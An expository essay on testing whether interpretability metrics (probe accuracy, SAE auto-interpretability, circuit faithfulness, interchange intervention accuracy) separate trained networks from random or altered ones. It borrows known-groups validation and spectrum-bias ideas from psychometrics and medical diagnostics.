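# Testing whether interpretability metrics discriminate between systems known to differ

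## What interpretability metrics measure, and why a high score can mislead

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside neural networks. Its methods produce explanations, such as a map of the pixels that mattered to a decision or a list of the components that carry out a task. Interpretability metrics are meant to measure how good those explanations are. Researchers use them to choose between methods and to decide which findings to believe, so misinterpreting a high score can lead them to choose a worse method or believe a false finding. Brain imaging researchers faced a similar problem earlier.

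Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. An ordinary analysis of 8,064 voxels, the small blocks into which a scan divides space, marked 16 as significantly active during the photographs. Several formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

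The mistake was not correcting for the number of tests. The analysis tests every voxel separately at a threshold of p < 0.001, so each test has a one in a thousand chance of a false alarm. Over 8,064 voxels, noise alone would produce about eight false alarms, and because neighboring voxels share noise, these tend to clump into something that looks like a brain region. Once Bennett and colleagues made the correction, no voxel was significant, even at very lenient thresholds. In the journal version, Bennett, Baird and colleagues found that about a quarter of the 260 papers with this kind of analysis in the 2008 volume of *NeuroImage* had skipped the correction. Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) rightly argue in *Go Figure* that the salmon study's only message was to correct for multiple comparisons, though people often cite it as proof that functional MRI is unreliable.

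*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" only for cases where someone runs a full analysis on a system known to contain no relevant mechanism and still gets an explanation. The system is typically an untrained network with random weights. In the original salmon study, chance was the right baseline, but the standard analysis miscalculated it. With neural networks, the conclusion can be wrong even when chance is calculated correctly, because an untrained network often scores well above chance.

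The central question is whether a metric must give different scores to two systems already known to differ in the property it is said to measure. A known-groups test checks whether the scores differ.

### Network, method, metric and claim

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives using a large table of other numbers, the weights, which are the same for every input. The results are that layer's activations, which change with the input. Before training, the weights are set randomly (random initialization), and training adjusts them little by little to improve the outputs. The rest of the network's design is fixed before training, so whatever the network has learned is in its weights.

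Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied ELMo, a 2018 language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector (a list of numbers). They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to identify each word's part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from its first-layer vector alone. The probe chose the correct tag, out of 45, 97.2% of the time.

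In this example, ELMo is the network, the probe is the method, and the 97.2% score is the metric. The claim is whatever someone concludes from that score, for instance that ELMo learned grammar by reading text. The probe is trained separately from ELMo, on sentences that people labeled by hand.

The 97.2% measures the probe and the vectors together. The claim also requires that training put the information in the vectors and that ELMo uses it, and a larger sample would not establish either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this kind of mismatch between the quantity measured and the quantity the claim is about as a failure mode.

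If a random network scored as well as ELMo on a probe, we could not infer from ELMo's score what training had done. The result would not make ELMo a worse language model, and the probe might still be working exactly as designed.

### The main families of metrics

Saliency maps mark the parts of an input that most affect a network's output. For image classifiers, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method as tracing gradients from the output back to the input to estimate how sensitive the prediction is to each pixel. One way to score such attributions is to change the parts rated as important and see whether the output changes accordingly.

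Probes predict a property from a network's activations, as in the ELMo example. The usual metric is accuracy or, for numerical properties, the share of the property's variation that the probe predicts (R²).

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few active units out of a very large dictionary. Researchers hope that each of these units, called latents, stands for a recognizable concept. There are far too many latents to label by hand, so a language model writes a short explanation of each one, and a language model then uses that explanation to predict where in a text the latent is active. The auto-interpretability score measures how good these predictions are. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that SAEs can score about as well on language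 models with random weights as on trained ones.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out some task. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives an example made of two attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. The model reads "Dursley" in pieces. One head records that "urs" came after "D", and when "D" appears again, the other head uses that record to predict "urs". The usual metric for a circuit is faithfulness, or how closely it matches what the network computes. A common test is to replace the activations of everything outside the circuit with reference values and measure how much of the original performance remains. In one version, Barez and colleagues divide performance with only the circuit active by the whole network's performance,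 so a value near 1 means the circuit alone performs about as well as the whole network.

Causal abstraction tests whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. For example, a network that adds three numbers might add the first two and then the third. To test this, researchers run the network on 4 + 5 + 6, copy the internal state that supposedly holds the 9, and paste it into a run on 1 + 2 + 3. If the proposal is right, the network should now output 12, the sum of 9 and 3. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps that produce the output the algorithm predicts.

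Probe accuracy, circuit faithfulness and IIA look like very different instruments, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* fits all of them into one scheme. Choose a set of questions q about the network, a class of permitted explanations e, and a measure of error D. An explanation's risk is then its average error over the questions:

L(e) = average over q of D(the network's true answer to q, the answer e gives to q)

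IIA, for instance, is 1 − L(e) when the questions are swaps and each wrong prediction counts as one error. The formula does not depend on whether the network was trained, so an explanation of a random network can have a very low risk. In a sense that low risk is justified, since the explanation describes the network correctly.

### Why chance is the wrong baseline

A score needs a baseline, and the usual one is chance performance. But a probe can beat chance whenever the activations carry any information about the answer, and that information can come from the input data or the architecture as well as from training. A flexible enough method can also produce part of the score itself. All of these except training can raise the score of an untrained network.

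Comparing an explanation with other explanations doesn't show whether its score depends on the network's training either. The evaluation protocol that Barez and colleagues recommend includes baselines such as random directions among the activations, single neurons and supervised probes. These sensible baselines can show that an elaborate method beats a simpler one, but they are all applied to the same trained network.

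The influence of the input data is easiest to see with text. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports an experiment in which probes were trained to tell positive from negative film reviews, using the activations of BERT, another language model of ELMo's generation, and of 100 copies of BERT with fresh random weights. Every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. This is probably because even a random network gives the word "terrible" the same starting vector each time it appears, and a probe can learn that this vector goes with bad reviews. Beating guessing was therefore not evidence that BERT had learned about sentiment. The result doesn't prove that BERT learned nothing about it, and its advantage over the random copies did grow in the later layers. On parts of speech, the trained BERT did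 better than the random copies, but only in its middle layers, and by much less than it beat always guessing the most common tag.

Part of the reason that structure in the data survives random weights is simple algebra, which Heap and colleagues set out. Suppose the vector x entering a layer is a mixture of a few active causes out of many. Write x = Dz, where z is a long list of causes, mostly zeros, and D is the matrix that squeezes them into a shorter vector. Multiplying by a weight matrix W gives

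Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The sparse list z is unchanged, with WD in place of D. This identity holds whether or not W is trained. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, which the identity doesn't cover, so it shows how sparse structure could pass through a random network, but not how much of it does.

The data used to compute a metric can also make a high score misleading. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined auto-interpretability scores on Neuronpedia, a public site that stores SAE latents and their explanations. In one common task, a language model sees short passages with some tokens (words or pieces of words) marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. Neuronpedia cuts its passages around the point where the latent is most active, which puts the peak on the middle token in 91.3% of the active examples. Chen tested a rule that ignores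 the explanation and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked. Its balanced accuracy was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations and 0.5 for guessing.

The site doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the code. When Chen replaced the least certain part of the reconstruction with random placement, the rule still reached 0.880. There was little sign that the language models had used the shortcut, although only 16 test items per model could have revealed it. The explanations may well be fine, but 0.838 on those items is poor evidence that they are. Chen also built passages without the position cue and gave one scoring model either the right explanations or shuffled ones. The correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with the shuffled ones, the kind of gap one would hope for.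 *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) describes a similar check for explanations that link feature values to a model's output, which is to scramble each explanation so that the effects keep their sizes but lose their connection to the feature values, and then score it again.

The architecture can add structure that was not in the data. Heap and colleagues generated toy inputs from sparse causes, along with Gaussian noise of the same mean and spread as a control, and trained SAEs on both. The SAEs needed far fewer active units to reconstruct the structured inputs than to reconstruct the noise equally well. The researchers then passed both sets through a small two-layer network with random weights and trained new SAEs on the outputs. Most of the difference disappeared, and the outputs looked fairly sparse for both kinds of input. An SAE trained on activations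 like these would find sparse structure that does not come from training and comes only slightly from the input. Heap and colleagues leave open whether this effect or structure preserved from the data matters more in a full-sized random language model.

Whether a score is misleading also depends on the claim it is used to support. Another experiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, with the small language model Pythia-160m. The starting vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through randomized layers lowered it to about 0.38, while the trained layers raised it slightly. But the starting vectors kept their trained values in every condition, so the 0.45 is partly a product of training. It is misleading only as evidence that the later layers create the geographic information.

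Hewitt and Liang's experiment shows how much a flexible method can add to a score. They made a control task that randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags, which stays the same in every sentence. ELMo cannot have learned these random assignments, so a probe can do well only by memorizing them. Hewitt and Liang tested both the linear probe and a more flexible one with a hidden layer.

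| Probe | Accuracy on real parts of speech | Accuracy on random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are nearly equal in accuracy on real tags, but the flexible one does almost as well on random tags, so its 97.3 is much weaker evidence about how ELMo represents parts of speech. The choice of measure can even reverse a conclusion about which layer represents them better. With the linear probe, ELMo's first layer has higher accuracy than its second (97.2 to 96.6), but the second has a larger difference between accuracy on real and random tags (31.4 to 26.0).

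A probe's accuracy on the random tags of a control task depends partly on the network's activations, although the task is meant to isolate the probe's contribution. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that this accuracy drops substantially when the same probes run on a random network. That makes sense, since a probe has to recognize a word before it can recall the word's tag, and some activations make words easier to recognize than others. This overlap is a reason to run the whole procedure, with the same data, architecture and method, on a system that lacks the property, instead of trying to estimate each influence separately and subtract it.

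## How psychologists check a test against groups known to differ

Psychologists have long used known-groups tests because they usually have nothing better to check a personality test against. Anxiety has no standard unit that could be used the way a known weight is used to check a kitchen scale. Interpretability researchers have the same problem, because nobody has a complete and correct explanation of a large network to compare others with.

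### Construct validity

Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what psychologists should investigate before publishing a test. Cronbach and Meehl, who both took part in this work, explained the main idea to come out of it in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955).

Some tests are easy to check. An employer who picks workers with a block puzzle cares only whether the scores predict good work, and can later compare the scores with how well the workers did. A teacher can defend a spelling test by showing that its words are a fair sample of those the class had to learn. Neither approach works for a test of anxiety. Anxiety is a construct, which Cronbach and Meehl define as an attribute that we assume people have and that we assume their test results reflect. A psychiatrist can rate how anxious someone is, but that rating is also fallible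 and may be no better than the test.

Cronbach and Meehl invent an example in which scores on test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed a psychology exam. This correlation needs interpreting only when someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might sweat more when they fail. Cronbach and Meehl then add more results to the example. X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is. Average scores fall in order across four diagnosed groups: anxiety state, reactive depression, "normal" and psychopathic personality. X has almost no correlation with social class or vocational aims, which counts against ambition. Each result alone could have another explanation, but it is hard to think of something other than anxiety that would produce all of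 them.

The predictions come from what Cronbach and Meehl call a nomological network, the web of laws that connects a construct to other constructs and to things we can observe. A prediction about groups therefore assumes at least that X measures anxiety and that people with the diagnosis are more anxious. This also means the same test can be valid for one conclusion and invalid for another. In their words, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." For instance, the probe's score on ELMo is better evidence about what a probe can read than about what ELMo learned.

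Psychologists still disagree about what validity is. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick combined the separate kinds of validity into one broad concept that also covers the social consequences of using a score. Bandalos (2018) writes in *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences* that no definition satisfies everyone in the debate. The disagreement is mostly about how much the term should cover, and the group comparison doesn't depend on how it is resolved.

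### What a difference between groups can prove

Cronbach and Meehl take their example of a group comparison from Thurstone and Chave, who built a questionnaire to measure attitudes toward the church. Church members and people who didn't go to church scored differently on it. Thurstone and Chave weren't trying to measure attendance, which would have been easier to count directly. But if the two groups had scored the same, it would have been hard to believe that the questionnaire measured attitudes toward the church.

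A very close match between scores and groups would also have been suspicious. Some people go to church to please their families, and some who stay at home think well of the church, so the two groups should overlap in attitude. A questionnaire that sorted them perfectly would probably be measuring attendance. Cronbach and Meehl make the same point about intelligence tests. Psychologists first chose test items partly because older children did better on them, but an item that correlated 0.95 with age among elementary school pupils would be suspect, because children of the same age would differ very little on it.

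Failing to separate groups known to differ can count heavily against a test, while succeeding supports it only modestly. The support is stronger when the test succeeds with very different kinds of groups. One scale of the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire, was built from the answers of hospital patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Hunters in Minnesota who had carelessly shot someone scored higher on it than other hunters. High school students whose classmates judged them least responsible scored more than a standard deviation above those judged most responsible. Professional actors also scored high. Anyone who thinks the scale measures something else has to find a quality that careless hunters and actors share. The evidence is a little weaker than it sounds, because the experts who predicted the hunters' results named this scale, another one, or both, which gave them more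 than one way to be right.

Psychologists can also come to trust a test more than the groups first used to check it. Early users of the Binet intelligence scale valued it because its scores agreed with teachers' opinions of their pupils, and would have dropped it otherwise. By 1955, Cronbach and Meehl wrote that if three teachers complained that a child with an IQ of 135 was stupid, psychologists would look for what was misleading the teachers. Psychologists trusted the test by then because many of its other predictions had been correct.

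### The procedure in steps

A known-groups test has five steps. *Cross-cultural adaptation and psychometric validation of the Chichewa (Malawi) PedsQL™ 4.0* applied them to a questionnaire on children's quality of life.

1. State the construct. Here it was quality of life as far as health affects it, as children themselves report it.
2. Choose groups on grounds that don't involve the test. The researchers compared sick children with healthy ones.
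3. Predict the direction and size of the difference. From earlier findings, they expected sick children to have worse scores, by a moderate to large amount relative to the spread of scores.
4. Measure everyone in the same way.
5. Compare the result with the prediction. They used a t-test to ask whether the groups differed at all, and an effect size to ask by how much.

In the second step, too few children with chronic illnesses took part, so the researchers grouped them with the acutely ill children. The comparison could therefore test whether the questionnaire distinguishes sick children from healthy ones, but not whether it distinguishes chronic illness from acute illness.

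Cronbach and Meehl give three possible explanations for a failed prediction. The test may not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or the study may have been a poor test of the prediction. Heap and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders score about as well on random language models as on trained ones, and all three explanations could apply. The scores may not measure what matters about a trained model. Random models may contain the kind of structure that produces high scores, in which case it was a mistake to expect a gap. Or the experiment may have used text or settings that hid a real gap. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right from the equal scores alone. If they change the test or the theory in response, they need fresh data to check the new version, because the change may only fit chance features of the old sample. Cronbach and Meehl are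 stricter with people who only want to use a test. They say these people should stop using it if the evidence from a proper study is mostly negative, until someone has explained that evidence.

The steps above use each person's score. Hattie and Cooksey (1984) added a method that needs only each group's mean. Published studies usually report means but seldom raw scores, so a researcher can use many groups that other people have already tested. With enough groups, the researcher can predict a whole ordering, like that of the four diagnosed groups in the anxiety example, which is much harder to get right by luck than a single difference. However, means don't show how much the groups overlap. A gap of five points is large if people within each group differ by two points, but small if they differ by twenty.

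### What health researchers ask for today

The most detailed current rules come from COSMIN, an initiative to improve the choice of measures in health research. *COSMIN guideline for systematic reviews of patient-reported outcome measures version 2.0* (Mokkink, Elsman and Terwee, 2024) covers questionnaires in which patients describe their own health. It classes both comparisons between groups and correlations between instruments as "hypotheses testing for construct validity". A questionnaire passes if at least 75% of the results agree with hypotheses researchers set beforehand.

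That is only one of nine properties to check, and it comes late in the order. The first is content validity, which means that the questions are relevant, cover everything important and make sense to patients. If there is strong evidence that a questionnaire fails on content, Mokkink and colleagues advise reviewers to skip the other properties. A review of questionnaires for people with diabetes found that only 27% of the diabetes-specific ones had sufficient content validity.

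Mokkink and colleagues also treat every version and subscale of a test as a separate instrument, and a change in the scoring rule counts as a new version. By that standard, replacing the language model that does the scoring in auto-interpretability creates a new instrument, and evidence for the old one doesn't automatically carry over.

*Structural Validity, Reliability, Measurement Invariance, and Construct Validity* (Verdoodt, Reijnders and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the guideline's checklist in a supplement. Reviewers using it first check whether the developers described the construct clearly and had a theory or other rationale for it. They then rate the quality of each validation study by its worst feature, so a large sample can't make up for a bad design.

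The 75% threshold is a convention. Mokkink and colleagues say they based their update mainly on discussion among themselves because they lacked empirical evidence. The threshold also gives easy and hard predictions equal weight, so a test can meet it with three safe predictions confirmed, despite an informative failure on a fourth.

Researchers often do less than the rules ask. *The Dermatology Life Quality Index (DLQI) used as the benchmark in validation* covers 14 studies that compared known groups using a common questionnaire on skin disease, and only six reported effect sizes. The review also had to include studies that had stated no hypothesis in advance. Even careful hypotheses can be vague about how groups will differ. *A COSMIN systematic review of instruments for evaluating health-related quality of life* examined questionnaires for a rare swelling disorder. It gave numbers for expected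 correlations, such as at least 0.40 between instruments that measure similar things, but its hypothesis about groups was only that patients with worse disease would score significantly lower.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

A test can separate two groups because it measures the intended trait, or because it measures something else in which they also differ. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed checking convergent and discriminant validity to look for the second problem. A test has convergent validity if it agrees with other ways of measuring the same trait, and discriminant validity if it does not agree too closely with tests of other traits.

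To check both, researchers measure several traits with several methods and put all the correlations in one table. Two measurements of the same trait by different methods should correlate more highly than measurements of different traits, even when those share a method. Campbell and Fiske found that published results often failed this test. In one study, researchers measured hunger and thirst in laboratory animals with an activity wheel and with an obstruction box. Hunger on the wheel correlated 0.87 with thirst on the wheel, about as highly as either measurement correlated with a repeat of itself. It correlated only 0.48 with hunger in the box, which suggests that the wheel scores largely reflected how the animals behaved in the wheel.

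The classic example of a failed test is a 1930s test of social intelligence. Three of its parts, on memory, comprehension and vocabulary, correlated only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another. They correlated at least as well with the parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness, so the test gave little evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability.

The word "discriminant" causes confusion because a test that separates two groups discriminates between them in the everyday sense. Separating the groups is known-groups evidence, while discriminant validity means that the test has low correlations with measures of other things. *Psychometric properties of patient-reported outcome measures for health-related quality of life*, a review of questionnaires for patients with multiple myeloma, distinguishes between them for this reason.

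A test can easily separate groups known to differ without measuring what it was designed to measure. The social intelligence test might well have separated good diplomats from bad ones by measuring general intelligence, if the good ones had more of it. An interpretability metric could likewise separate trained networks from random ones perfectly and still be only an indirect measure of accuracy. The known-groups result would be the same either way, so a researcher could also compare networks that are equally accurate, or check how closely the metric follows accuracy across many trained networks.

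### How the comparison can mislead

The easiest way to make a test look good is to choose groups that are very far apart. Suppose that a pain questionnaire has five levels of severity, that the average score rises by one point per level, and that scores within each level follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of two. The probability that a random person from a higher level outscores a random person from a lower one is

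Φ(gap between the averages / (2 × √2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Between the highest and lowest levels the gap is 4 and the probability is 92%. Between neighboring levels the gap is 1 and the probability is 64%, when tossing a coin would give 50%. The questionnaire is equally good in both comparisons.

*Psychometric validation of the Chronic Ocular Pain Questionnaire (COP-Q)* reports the same pattern in a real questionnaire on eye pain. When researchers grouped patients by an overall severity rating, most neighboring groups differed clearly, with effect sizes from 0.52 to 2.97. But when they used a different severity rating, no part of the questionnaire could reliably tell mild pain from moderate. They would have missed this if they had compared only the mildest and most severe cases.

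Medical researchers call this problem spectrum bias. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* explains that researchers can introduce it unintentionally by recruiting sick and healthy people separately. They then never have to deal with patients whose condition is uncertain, so they tend to end up with clear cases on both sides. For example, carcinoembryonic antigen, a blood protein that doctors hoped would reveal cancer, gave promising early results but later disappointed. By 1978 critics had traced such failures partly to studies with too narrow a range of patients and controls. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Diagnostic and Prognostic Serum Biomarkers* later pooled 42 studies of the protein as a test for colorectal cancer and found that it caught 46% of cancers and correctly cleared 89% of people without one.

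Two analyses give rough estimates of the bias using the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. Among 218 evaluations of medical tests, those that compared established patients with a separate control group gave odds ratios 3.0 times as high as those that used ordinary clinical patients (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). Tripling the odds ratio for carcinoembryonic antigen while keeping the false-positive rate the same would make the test appear to catch about 72% of cancers instead of 46%. A later analysis of 487 studies estimated that the most extreme design, which compares severe cases with healthy controls, inflated the odds ratio by a factor of 4.9, but only five studies used that design and the confidence interval was 0.6 to 37.

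Even the 46% may be too high. Studies of this protein still differ in whether their controls are healthy people or patients with harmless bowel disease, according to *Diagnostic value of combined serum CEA and CA19-9 in colorectal cancer*. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) warn in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that a test's accuracy varies with the population, so a figure from one setting may not hold in another.

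A fully trained network and one with random weights differ about as much as severe cases and healthy volunteers do. A metric that separates them may still be useless for choosing between two trained networks, which is what most people want it for. But failing to separate them is more worrying than failing on a closer comparison, because such a large difference should be easy to detect.

Groups that differ on the construct usually differ in other ways too. Church members in the 1920s may have been older than people who stayed at home, or keener to give respectable answers, and a questionnaire that measured only the wish to seem respectable might have separated the two groups just as well. Researchers can reduce this problem by adding groups that differ in other ways, as with the hunters and the actors, or by matching the groups on the trait behind the rival explanation. A larger sample would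 only make the estimate of the wrong difference more precise.

Finally, the comparison can become circular. If a researcher picks the highest and lowest scorers on a test, the difference between their scores is not evidence that the test works. The circularity is usually harder to see. If doctors know the result of a new test when they make the diagnosis, the diagnosis will tend to agree with it. In the analysis of 218 evaluations, odds ratios were 1.3 times as high when doctors knew the result (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 1.9). The makers of the intelligence tests had picked the items partly for their agreement with age, so it was no surprise that older children scored higher. A researcher makes the same mistake by adjusting an interpretability metric until it separates two networks and then offering those two networks as evidence for the metric.

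### From people to networks

Most of the procedure carries over to neural networks. The known difference between two networks may be their training or a planted mechanism, which is a circuit, feature or behavior that someone deliberately built into one of them. The matching network without the mechanism is called the absent twin.

| Element | With people | With neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Attitude toward the church | The property in the claim, such as grammar learned in training |
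| Instrument | A questionnaire and its scoring rule | The metric together with the method, data and any model that does the scoring |
| Groups | Church members and people who don't attend | Trained and random networks, or networks with a planted mechanism and their absent twins |
| Independent grounds | Attendance, or a diagnosis made without the test | A record of how each network was made |
| Prediction | Sick children score worse, by a moderate to large amount | Usually only which group should score higher |
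| Discriminant evidence | Low correlation with tests of other traits | Low correlation with accuracy, size and other properties outside the claim |
| Narrow spectrum | Only severe cases and healthy people | Only fully trained and fully random networks |
| Circular selection | Choosing people by their scores on the test | Choosing networks, layers or settings because the metric separated them |

The analogy is strongest where researchers can create the groups themselves. Psychologists mostly have to use groups that already exist, though Cronbach and Meehl describe a few attempts to create a difference. To test whether people remember unfinished tasks better when their pride is at stake, an experimenter can give instructions that engage people's pride and instructions that do the opposite, then compare what they recall. Porteus found that patients did worse on his maze test after brain surgery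 but no worse on ordinary verbal tests, and argued that the maze was the better measure of planning. Researchers could not repeat the operation on a matched group just to check the maze test. With a network, a researcher can make as many copies as the budget allows, change one thing in half of them, and know which copies were changed.

A test that perfectly separated churchgoers from others would be suspicious, because the two groups' attitudes overlap. But if a circuit is present in every network in one group and none in the other, the groups may not overlap, and a good metric could separate them completely.

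Groups that researchers create for a test can still differ in unintended ways. Cronbach and Meehl discuss coaching, which can raise pupils' test scores by improving their thinking or only their test-taking. If their schoolwork doesn't improve too, the higher scores count against the test. Similarly, planting a circuit in a network may have side effects on its weights, and a metric that responds to these would pass the check without detecting the circuit.

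The analogy is weakest when it comes to predicting the size of the difference. The Malawi researchers could expect a moderate to large gap because others had already compared sick and healthy children. Interpretability researchers seldom have a theory of how much lower a random network should score on faithfulness or auto-interpretability, and the correct score may not be zero, since some structure in the data survives random weights. Suppose a trained network scores 0.80 and a random one 0.74. The trained network scores higher, as predicted, but without an expected size nobody can tell whether the metric has missed most of a large difference or correctly measured a small one.

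## Choosing the systems to compare

The two groups in a known-groups test depend on the claim being tested. If the claim is that a network learned grammar from text, the natural comparison is a copy of the network that was not trained on text. If the claim is that one attention head carries out a task, the metric has to distinguish that head from the others around it, so a random network is little help.

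### Three levels of comparison

Researchers can compare whole systems, parts of one system, or explanations of one part. Comparing whole systems, such as a trained network and a random one, tests claims about what a network has learned or contains. This comparison is the easiest to set up because researchers can group the networks using only a record of how each was trained.

Comparing parts of one network tests claims about where a computation happens. Researchers have to know in advance which parts perform it, so they usually build the network themselves or plant a circuit in it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a toy network whose input is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A third node, C, could be added that copies the input but has no connection to the output. A common way to score a node is to set it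 to 0 and measure how much the output changes. Setting either A or B to 0 changes nothing, because the other still carries the input. All three nodes therefore score zero, even though only A and B contribute to the output. Setting a node to 1 when the input is 0 works better, because this changes the output for A and B but not for C.

Researchers can also compare explanations by keeping the component fixed and varying only its explanation, as Chen did by scoring right and shuffled explanations of the same latents. This requires knowing which explanation is right, so researchers often generate the data themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations by adding together about 20 directions at a time from a set of 3,200. They could then check whether an SAE trained on these activations recovered the directions, as it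 should. In one setting, one SAE design found 43% of the directions and three others found only 7 to 9%, but all four reconstructed the activations about equally well, so reconstruction quality did not distinguish the better explanation from the worse ones.

### What each null model keeps and destroys

Neuroscientists who study the brain's wiring also have to choose null models. They compare the brain's network with randomized networks that preserve some of its attributes, as *A simulated annealing algorithm for randomizing weighted networks* explains. The most widely used version swaps connections but doesn't change how many each region has. *Contributions of network structure, chemoarchitecture and diagnostic categories* uses this version alongside a stricter one that also roughly preserves the connections' lengths. If a result stands out against the looser null model but not the stricter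 one, connection lengths may explain it.

Null models for neural networks differ in the same way:

| Null model | Destroys | Keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at initialization | Everything training did, including any change in the size of the weights | Architecture and starting weights | Did training change the score at all? |
| Weights redrawn with matched mean and variance | The arrangement of the weights | Architecture and the typical size of the weights in each matrix | Does the score depend on how training arranged the weights? |
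| Redrawn weights, trained embeddings kept | What the layers learned | The learned starting vector of each token | Do the layers add anything to the starting vectors? |
| One block reinitialized | What that block learned | The rest of the network | Does the score depend on that block? |
| Activations rotated | Any match between concepts and single neurons | All the information in the activations | Are single neurons special, or would other directions do as well? |
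| Labels shuffled | The link between inputs and labels | Inputs, architecture and training procedure | Does the score depend on a real relationship in the data? |
| Inputs replaced by noise | Any consistent link between a token and its vector | The trained layers | How high is the score when the input has no structure to explain? |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Later learning | Earlier learning | Does the score follow the progress of training? |

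A randomly initialized network may already contain parts of an algorithm, so a metric that detects them isn't necessarily wrong. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) left a transformer's layers random and trained only its embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens. The resulting networks could add decimal numbers and check whether parentheses balance. The random layers already had these abilities, and training only had to find a suitable way to encode the inputs.

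Heap and colleagues redrew the weights by replacing each trained matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. Shuffling the trained entries within each matrix is a little stricter, because it preserves every individual value. In another version, they kept the trained embeddings and the matrix that turns the final activations into predictions.

Reinitializing one block is easy but can have surprisingly little effect. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) tried both resetting a layer to its values from before training and giving it new random values. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, new random values in any layer reduced accuracy to the level of guessing, but resetting any layer except the first did almost no harm. ResNet152, a much deeper image classifier, has connections that carry information past each block. Resetting a single block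 raised its error rate on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, from 31.7% to an average of only 32.4%. A metric that gives the altered and intact networks the same score may therefore be correct, so researchers should check that the network's behavior has changed before they expect the score to change.

Rotation mixes the units in a layer without losing information. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) counted how many distinct visual concepts matched at least one of 256 units in an image classifier. After a random rotation, the count fell by 80%, although the next layer could undo the rotation and produce the same output. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops, so rotation can also provide groups that differ by degree.

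Researchers can shuffle the labels used to train either the network or a probe. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes training the network on shuffled labels and checking that its saliency maps change. Such a network still learns something, but it has to memorize the labels. For a probe, researchers can instead leave the network unchanged and shuffle only the probe's labels, for much the same reason that Hewitt and Liang used random tags.

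In the noise version, Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, so auto-interpretability scores should be at chance. This is a useful floor, but a metric can score above it just because each token has a consistent vector, which is also true in a random network.

Including partly trained checkpoints is the best way to avoid comparing only extreme cases. These checkpoints are also useful for metrics that need a working network. For example, one common SAE metric measures how much of a language model's performance remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. Heap and colleagues point out that this metric makes no sense for a random network, which performs badly with or without the replacement.

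All of these null models leave the method unchanged. Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained language model and fixed parts of the SAE at random values. In one version they froze the directions the SAE uses to rebuild activations, and in another the weights that determine which inputs activate each latent. This tests whether a score depends on what the SAE learned, but it can't show what the language model learned because the language model is the same throughout.

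The available compute may limit which systems can be compared. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, rotating activations or reinitializing a block takes one pass through the network or less. Training a network on shuffled labels takes a full training run. Testing SAEs takes more compute still, because each altered network needs its own SAE. Korznikov and colleagues report that each SAE they trained took about 12 hours on one high-end GPU.

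### Confounds and matching

One confound in comparing trained and freshly initialized networks is the size of their weights, which could itself explain a difference in their scores. In *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) examined 104 checkpoints of the language model T5 and found that the norm of its weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) grew in proportion to the square root of the number of training steps. The norm also grew in every smaller transformer they trained.

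Suppose someone proposed the norm as an interpretability metric. For n weights with mean m and standard deviation s, it is

norm = √(n(m² + s²))

If a network has a million weights with a mean of zero, and their standard deviation grows from 0.02 at initialization to 0.05 after training, the norm of the weights rises from 20 to 50. A metric that used this norm as its score would rank every trained network of this kind above every untrained one, and so pass the known-groups test perfectly without measuring interpretability.

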